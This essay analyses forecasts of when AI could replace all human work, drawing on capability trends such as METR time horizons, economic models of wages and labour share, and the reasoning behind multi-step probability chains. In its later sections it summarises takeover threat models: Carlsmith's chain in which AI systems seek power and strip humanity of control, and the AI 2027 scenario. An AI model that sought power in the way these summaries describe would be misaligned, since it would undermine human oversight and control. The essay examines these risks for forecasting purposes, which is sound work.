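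Some evidence suggests that AI ability is general, at least in work that involves text. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge how well more than 40 language models did tasks from the workers' own jobs. Newer models were better at both short and long tasks, and success rates were substantial in every family of occupations, from 47% in law to 73% for the text-based parts of installation and repair. Wan and colleagues compared ten models on 20 randomly chosen work activities and on 20 others. The models ranked similarly on both sets, which would not happen if their abilities were independent.

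Complete dependence is just as hard to defend, because the same model can be very good at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an agent that moved an article from one website to another but invented the footnotes. A reasonable forecaster would therefore choose something like the last two rows and spend most of her effort on general AI and what might resist it.

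### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely used measure of the trend. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

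*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, METR (2026) had enlarged the set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Most recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

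To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length and works out how many doublings remain:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27 hours)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. Reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling is 22 months from November 2026. The table gives the dates for three targets, using both this doubling time and the older one.

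| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | autumn 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | spring 2030 | summer 2033 |

Large errors in the starting point hardly change these dates. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, but at the current pace horizons grow that much in 13 months.

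The dates depend far more on whether the doubling continues and on the choice of target. METR's data don't show whether a model would need a one-month horizon, a one-year horizon or some other length to do every job. Many jobs consist of short tasks. A taxi driver's, for example, rarely last more than an hour or two. Using this trend to date full automation therefore requires an assumption about what length of software task is equivalent to all human work.

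### Tests on real work

METR's tasks also differ in kind from most jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise a single mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workplace tasks often depend on one another, and that it may be unclear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well.

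GDPval is one of several tests designed to be closer to real jobs. It uses tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Wan and colleagues point out that the 44 occupations are all mainly knowledge work and make up less than 5% of US occupations.

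The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as designing a product or building a game. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on about 2.5% of them. That figure is more than a year old and is a poor guide to today's models, but it can be compared with the results from GDPval, which came out within weeks of the index. The best models were already close to the experts on GDPval. The difference shows how much measured performance depends on whether a test supplies a neatly defined task or a whole project.

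The February article from Epoch AI also reports a test of AI agents on three tasks from its author's own job. None of the results was good enough to use. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors, even after two rounds of comments, that the author preferred to start again. The third task, moving an article, ended with invented footnotes. The author gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, moving an article by mid-2028, and writing one by late 2028 or early 2029. Three tasks judged by one person are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since.

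OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures for tasks that its researchers actually handed to AI agents.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a rough time horizon for this work. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. That is fast, but the later figure is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling roughly every year and a half. These estimates are crude because they rest on four numbers, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

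Naam makes a similar point about reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and argues that it is growing far more slowly than popular forecasts imply. Some of the gap between these horizons and METR's arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the problem might be up to ten times faster, but this cannot explain a difference in growth rates.

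### From a benchmark date to all work

A trend on a benchmark therefore dates only part of what full automation requires, and three other parts may take longer.

AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and coding than in work where success is slow to appear or a matter of judgement. METR's November update included some of these hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They may well improve at both tasks, but how quickly cannot be inferred from a doubling time measured on tasks that are easy to check.

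**Physical work.** Mertens and colleagues left purely physical tasks out of their study, and METR's main trend doesn't include any. Even on a computer, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate the screen visually, according to a METR finding cited by Epoch AI, although they have been growing at about the same rate. If that continues, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of only two years at the current pace. Robots need a separate forecast, because someone has to design them, make them cheap enough to beat human wages and build them in large numbers. Advanced AI could speed up the design, which is a reason to treat the dates for mental and physical work as related.

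Mertens and colleagues estimate that, if recent progress continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, at a minimally acceptable quality. Reaching 99% would take longer. In the third quarter of 2025, models failed at about 35% of three- to four-hour tasks, and the average failure rate was halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years. If that continues, failures will fall to 1% between about 2038 and 2042. If the odds of success instead keep growing by the same factor each year, failures will fall to 1% in about 2034. The data cover only about fifteen months and stop well short of 99% success, so they can't be used to determine which projection is right.

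New obstacles to automating a job can also appear as old ones are removed. Epoch AI gives the example of preparing for a podcast interview. If a model wrote better questions than the staff could, they would spend less time writing questions and more time asking good follow-ups during the conversation. A forecaster who had described the job as "writing questions" would have predicted its automation too early. Estimating how much the remaining tasks are worth requires economics.

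Full automation becomes feasible only when the last kind of work can be automated. If text work, judgement and physical work each have a 50% chance of being fully automatable by 2045, the chance that all three will be by then is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they depend entirely on the same breakthrough.

A forecaster can also use the trend to adjust a probability rather than to read off a date. Davidson's model, with some probability assigned to full automation never becoming feasible, gave 15% for feasibility by 2100. If she thinks gains this rapid are four times as likely in a world where full automation becomes feasible by then as in one where it doesn't, her 15% rises to 41%. The factor should be closer to one if she thinks AI could easily have become this good at checkable tasks even in a world where judgement and physical work can't be automated for another century.

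## Economic arguments about whether human work would remain

The demand factor is the chance that paid human work would disappear if machines could do every job and firms were using them. Capability trends don't settle it, because they are evidence only about what machines will be able to do. Ana put the demand factor at 50% without giving a reason.

The definition of feasibility requires a machine to work "more cheaply than human workers", which depends on the human wage. A machine that costs less than a worker paid £20 an hour may cost more than one paid £2. There is usually some wage at which hiring a person is still profitable. Whether human work remains depends on how low that wage is and whether anyone would accept it.

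### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. Suppose machines are better than people at both designing products and teaching lessons.

| | Designs per hour | Lessons per hour | Designs given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a person switches from designing to teaching for an hour, and a machine switches from teaching to designing for twelve minutes, the number of lessons stays the same and the economy gains three designs. People therefore keep teaching, although machines teach five times as fast. A teacher can charge up to a fifth of a machine's hourly rent, because a machine could do her hour's work in twelve minutes. If that rent is £100, her hourly wage can be as high as £20. It will not fall below £5, because she could earn that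 by designing.

When AI can do a worker's job better than she can, her wage depends on machine time being scarce. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that it will be, because AI needs computing power ("compute") and people do not. In the post's example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor $200, but the same compute could produce $2,000 of engineering. The compute therefore goes to engineering, and the human doctor sees the patient. The post argues that cheaper AI would not change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI.

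*What About the Horses* replies that this kind of reasoning usually assumes a fixed number of workers, which is a poor assumption for AI. If firms can build and run another machine for 50p an hour, competition will push the rent down to 50p, and the teacher's maximum wage will fall to 10p even though she still has a comparative advantage in teaching.

The fall in the teacher's wage would do her no harm if everything she buys became cheaper in proportion. At the new rent, a machine can produce a lesson for 5p and a design for 2.5p, so her 10p buys two lessons or four designs, as her £20 did. She would be worse off if food and housing didn't become cheaper too. Both need land and energy, which machines also use. If the machines' owners bid for these, a day's food might still cost £4, and she would earn 80p for eight hours' work.

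Noahpinion accepts this exception and suggests limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. According to the post, such limits probably won't be necessary, because the rising cost of chip factories, rather than energy, may restrict the supply of compute.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. It uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

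Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including machines that can replace people), K is capital and W is land. The wage equals the output that one more worker adds. With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel that fall.

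Wages could therefore hold up for many years after machines can do everything, and Epoch AI also thinks this is plausible. It expects wages to fall eventually because land is fixed and technology has physical limits. Even 1% annual productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because workers died and labour became scarce. If machines took their place, labour would stay plentiful and wages could remain below that level.

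The article's author guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These guesses allow for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers, but the author did not calculate them from the formula.

Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to lower the probability that human work disappears, though a weaker one than its supporters often suggest. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that the principle implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs. If a job paid 80p a day, a person with no other income could not live on it, and someone with a comfortable state income might not bother to do it.

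### Bottlenecks and new tasks

When machines take over part of a job, the remaining part can become more valuable. The economist William Baumol's example was a string quartet performance, which takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. As other work becomes more productive and wages rise, the performance becomes relatively more expensive.

Economists now call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. On this view, growth won't rise much until machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that capital's productivity within individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. The gains from past automation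 came mainly from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's projections that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do.

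"O-ring" models, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, describe products that are worthless if any step goes wrong. Suppose a product needs ten steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time. Raising her reliability on the last step to 99% increases the chance of a good product by 3.5 percentage points. If machines do the other nine steps with 99.9% reliability, the same improvement adds 8.9 points, so automation has made the improvement more than twice as valuable.

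These arguments assume that some tasks still need people, so they bear mainly on feasibility. Bottlenecks affect the demand factor only if the feasibility threshold can be met while some tasks still need people. If machines can do 99% of tasks, for example, the whole workforce could in principle move into the other 1%, and paid hours might barely fall.

The labour economist David Autor is among those who argue that work has survived because technology creates new tasks. Noahpinion's examples are digital media marketing and dance therapy, neither of which was a job in 1950. American median income, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 50% between 1974 and 2022 while machines kept taking over older tasks.

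*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) accepts this history but argues that new jobs recombine old abilities. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do all of this before language models existed. If machines have all the underlying abilities, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

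New tasks should therefore hardly change the demand factor, except for jobs that exist because a person does them. New tasks are a better reason to distrust feasibility estimates based on a list of today's occupations, since the list will be out of date.

### Preference for people and legal reservation

Some customers care whether a human does the work, as well as about the result. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship, and worship and personal care are other likely cases. Handmade goods may also confer status because human time is scarce. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that AI owners will have more money to spend on things humans produce.

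The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough gap in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh add that customers might not be able to tell the difference, since a robot priest, for example, might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

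Restrepo's objection is strong when customers mainly want an outcome, such as a cure, but weaker when they want the human performance itself. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, yet people still pay to watch humans play each other.

*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* replies that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or decent pay. But even a few such jobs could prevent labour replacement as defined here. If adults now average 20 hours of paid work a week, counting those without jobs, 1% of that is 12 minutes. Paid hours would stay above 1% of today's level if each adult bought an hour-long private lesson slightly more often than once every five weeks. At a threshold of 10%, each adult would have to buy two hours of lessons a week. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the strength of the preference.

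Preference for people is the strongest of these reasons to lower the demand factor, because it still applies even when machines are better at everything. This reason could weaken if people who grow up with AI companions care less about human ones, or if people who no longer need wages sing, coach or keep others company for free.

The law can also reserve work for people. Judges and elected politicians make up far less than 1% of the workforce, and jury service is occasional, so reserving these roles for people would preserve only a small share of total working hours. Requiring a person to supervise every class or approve every prescription would preserve many more. Korinek and Suh suggest that such rules may erode. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, it would become hard to justify leaving cases to people.

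### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, the limit of what machines can do moves up this ranking exponentially. A unit of capital can replace a unit of labour on any task below the limit, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

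Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier. People earn more than capital as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do 10/11, or 91%, of tasks. After that, the tasks only people can do no longer occupy everyone, so some people compete directly with machines, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages can therefore collapse while machines still can't do 9% of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

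Investment counteracts this, because a larger capital stock makes labour scarce again. The long-run outcome depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

If there is a hardest task, the automation frontier eventually passes it, and wages fall to the return on capital however much people save. In a simulation where this takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the twenty years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the paper's parameters, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a drop of 64%, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year.

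If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, machines never automate all of them, and wages depend on how quickly the share that needs people shrinks. The following figures use the paper's formulas and parameters and assume that this share shrinks at a constant rate.

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
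| More than 18% | None (wages fall to the return on capital) |

Up to 9%, faster automation raises wages because there is enough capital to make use of it. Beyond that, investment can't keep up.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. When 10% of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even at the slowest rate of automation in the table, and labour loses its advantage over capital after 25 years. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress makes workers more productive too. The paper does not combine the two effects in one model.

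The outcome therefore depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Korinek and Suh think it might, because the brain has finite computing capacity. A forecaster estimating the demand factor has already assumed that machines can do the hardest human task, so human work can continue indefinitely only if society chooses not to automate some of it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of it could keep wages growing.

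They also calculate that, with their parameters, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would limit the yearly decline in tasks done by humans to 9%. This policy would sacrifice little output at first but eventually almost all the output the economy could have had, so the temptation to abandon it would grow every year.

In the model, everyone supplies the same amount of labour at any wage, so people keep working after wages collapse. The model therefore does not forecast how many hours people would work. Estimating the probability of labour replacement from its wage results requires a separate judgement about who would work for so little.

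### Restrepo's model

Restrepo assumes that machines can do every kind of work given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing food and energy. He calls other work, perhaps hospitality and the arts, "supplementary".

In the long run, machines take part in all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage suggests that people and machines should specialise. If only people produced food, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while machines produced more and more of everything else, and food would hold back the whole economy. Moving some machines into food production would therefore be worthwhile. People can work alongside them or do some of the supplementary work alone.

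If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns the value of the compute her work saves. Her wage stays positive but stops growing, while total compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. That share is H / (Q + H), where Q is total compute and H is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work. Supplementary work that only people do would not prevent this, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the necessary compute.

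Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of the timing. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times their capacity. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2025. At that pace, it would match human capacity in 30 to 40 years, and labour's share would fall to 1% about twelve years later. Both dates would be much earlier if machines could do a person's work with less computing than a brain uses, or if capacity grew faster.

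Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for it, which is the danger in Epoch AI's argument. Restrepo thinks the damage to wages would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

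*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar split. In its model, AI has limited effects as long as production requires human thinking. Once it no longer does, AI does nearly all cognitive work, but a relatively stagnant human economy may continue alongside a booming AI economy.

Labour's share of income could therefore fall to a thousandth of 1% while every adult worked forty hours a week. That would not be labour replacement, which is about hours worked. Restrepo's model can't be used to predict whether hours would rise or fall, because it also holds the supply of labour fixed. Most people would need to keep working if the income from compute went to a few owners, but many might stop, even at today's wages, if everyone received a share.

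### Deciding, caring and ruling

The loss of paid work could also lead to role replacement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies that used machines to keep order would be in a similar position. It would also have no human officers who might refuse to obey.

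Competition would encourage firms and states to replace people with machines, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind. One institution also could not easily protect people from another. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, it would gain economic power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their official positions after they lose influence. Politicians might still pass laws while relying on AI to draft and interpret them and to advise which ones to pass. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that delegating decisions weakens the skills people would need to challenge those decisions. Machines could also take over caring for people as individuals choose AI companions or therapists, which can offer more patience and time than most people can.

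Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. On this view, most people might lose influence, but the few who control leading companies and states would keep theirs unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. The post's author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

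The critic nevertheless expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and thinks this could be good. The dispute is mainly about who would keep final control. Role replacement is incomplete if a dozen people can overrule the machines, but everyone else may notice little difference, so a forecaster has to state whose control counts.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke serious conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but weaker evidence that people would keep control, because states in conflict might also hand decisions to machines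 sooner.

### What can be measured now

Current data can inform each argument, but every one of them also depends on a judgement about conditions that don't yet exist.

| Subject | Measurable now | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Wages and the prices of compute, land and energy | Which resource will be scarce once machines can do everything |
| Bottlenecks | Pay for the tasks people still do where firms use AI | Whether any task will resist machines permanently |
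| New tasks | New occupations and how many people work in them | Whether new jobs will need people |
| Preference for people | The extra that customers pay for human service | Whether later generations will pay it |
| Legal reservation | The number of jobs that the law reserves for people | How long voters will accept the cost |
| Formal models | Hours worked and labour's share of income | Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity, and how much people would work without needing wages |
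| Role replacement | The share of major corporate decisions and popular media that AI produces | Whether people could take control back |

A customer who pays extra for a human therapist today may be paying for better therapy rather than for a human as such. To isolate the preference for a human, researchers could offer identical written advice under a human or an AI label and compare what people will pay. Evidence on whether people would work without financial need is harder to obtain. Lottery winners and heirs provide limited evidence, because they live in a society where most other people work and having a job still brings respect.

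## Scenario arguments and the effect of a long horizon

Arguments about the end of human work often tell a story in which AI learns to do research, the research produces better AI, cheap robots follow, and governments allow all of it. A forecaster can turn the story into a probability by listing its steps, estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the estimates. The product of feasibility, adoption and the end of demand for human work is a short chain of this kind. Adding steps makes a forecaster's doubts easier to see, but the number of steps can distort the result.

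### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the best-known chains while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its long-term prospects.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
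|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
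| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is close to role replacement, here forced on people by systems they no longer control.

Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for futures that reach the same end without passing through every step. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central figure varied with mood between 1% and 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total from 5% to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of the first five steps, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to double the total.

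The total is therefore fragile, but readers can still see from the chain where Carlsmith's doubts lie. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the third figure, keep the rest, and see how much that one disagreement changes the total.

### Vivid stories

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but it can also make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, yet its typical estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Psychologists call this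 mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Readers can make the same mistake with detailed AI scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It narrates the next few years and gives numerical forecasts in its appendices. In the story, AI systems come to value power and other things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) giving that development a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and added that any specific claim about an AI's goals is bound to be unlikely. A reader who finds the whole story plausible should therefore still give the exact sequence a very low probability. The scenario is more useful for checking whether a fast transition can be described without contradiction.

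### Many hedged steps

Long chains can also produce figures that are too low. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used ten steps to estimate the chance that AI would do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
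| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps multiply to 1.1% and the other five to 38%, so someone certain of all the technology would still end up below 40% with these figures. The pair wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

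Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten figures have a geometric mean of 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach even odds. Few people would be willing to give ten estimates of 93% in a row about technology and politics twenty years ahead, even if they thought the final outcome was as likely as not.

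Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he first called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people can use a warning about the conjunction fallacy to make almost any event look improbable. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver allowed at most a 50% chance for each, which gives 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

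The 2% may have been a reasonable figure in advance. The error was more likely in the later stages, where Silver had to imagine a world in which Trump had already won four times and ask what else would be true of it. People find this hard, and they change their minds much more when they see a success than when they imagine one. They also treat stages as compulsory when some can be skipped. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

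A made-up version of two steps from the 2043 chain shows how much bad conditioning can lower the final probability. Running costs and chip production both depend on how much computing power an AGI needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it needs little. If so, there is an 80% chance that costs fall far enough by 2043 and a 90% chance that production is sufficient. If it needs a lot, costs do not fall far enough by 2043, and there is a 35% chance that production is sufficient. Taken separately, the two steps have probabilities of 16% and 46%, the same as in the table, and their product is 7%. But costs fall far enough only if the AGI needs little computing power, so the second figure should be 90% and the product 14%.

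Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making this mistake. Their 46% is conditional on a world already on course for AGI, where companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do now. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation in such a world, because governments would have more to fear. This is a fair defence of the method, and correlations between steps can run in either direction, but it can't show that they adjusted each figure enough.

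Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem and an event that really does need ten uncertain things to happen is improbable. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who uses very few steps, or guesses the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to go right. Carlsmith also rebuilt the six-step argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weaker than it looks, because someone who already knows the first answer will tend to reproduce it.

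A harder test is to build a chain for the opposite outcome. For people to keep most paid work until 2100, a forecaster might require ten conditions, including that customers still prefer people, that voters keep protective laws, and that no large country abandons those laws. If she gives each condition 80%, the probability that human work survives is 11%. If she also gives 80% to each of ten steps to replacement, the probability of replacement is 11% too. One of the two outcomes must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%. They add up to about 21%, so some of her probabilities must be too low or some of her steps unnecessary. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith lists the steps to catastrophe, and that someone who listed what must go right to reach safety might arrive at a higher risk.

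### Unpacking an event into cases

Dividing an event into alternative cases, any one of which is enough, also tends to raise its judged probability. In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. The three cases cover the same deaths, but naming them reminded people of causes that the general phrase had not brought to mind.

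The effect can raise or lower the estimated probability of full replacement, depending on what the forecaster unpacks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five ways progress might be derailed and give them a combined probability of 62%. Tversky and Koehler's result suggests that they would have given a lower figure if they had asked only whether "something" would derail progress. In the same way, a writer who names eight separate routes to full automation will push its estimated probability up. Unpacking isn't always a mistake, since people do forget real possibilities. But if a forecaster unpacks only the obstacles or only the routes, that choice partly determines the estimate.

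### Brains, machines and unlimited time

All these chains have a deadline. Without one, a much shorter argument seems to make replacement nearly certain. The brain is a physical system, so a machine can in principle do whatever the brain does. Employers have strong reasons to want such machines, and engineers can keep trying to build them indefinitely.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of the first part in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as a person.

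1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is anything that stops people from using their capacity to build such a system, and Chalmers mentions disasters, a lack of inclination and active prevention. He also argues from evolution that since a process without foresight produced human intelligence, engineers, who have foresight, should eventually be able to produce it too. Neither argument requires the machine to be conscious, because both concern what it can do.

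Some critics deny that a computer could simulate the brain, even in principle. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical. But their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that it is a complex system that nobody can model mathematically accurately enough to simulate on a computer, because its behaviour depends on context and its rules change over time. The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding involves physical processes that no computer can simulate.

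If Landgrebe and Smith are right, their argument counts heavily against emulating a brain. It is much weaker against the route from evolution, which had no equations to work from. A machine can also do a job without modelling the person who used to do it, as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Landgrebe and Smith used the same argument to conclude that open-ended conversation was beyond machines, but language models now hold long conversations although nobody has written down a model of how the brain does it. Penrose's view would limit digital computers, but it leaves open the possibility of a non-digital machine that uses the same physics as the brain. These objections justify putting some probability on "never", particularly if the threshold is every single occupation, but they don't come close to showing that machines can't do most work.

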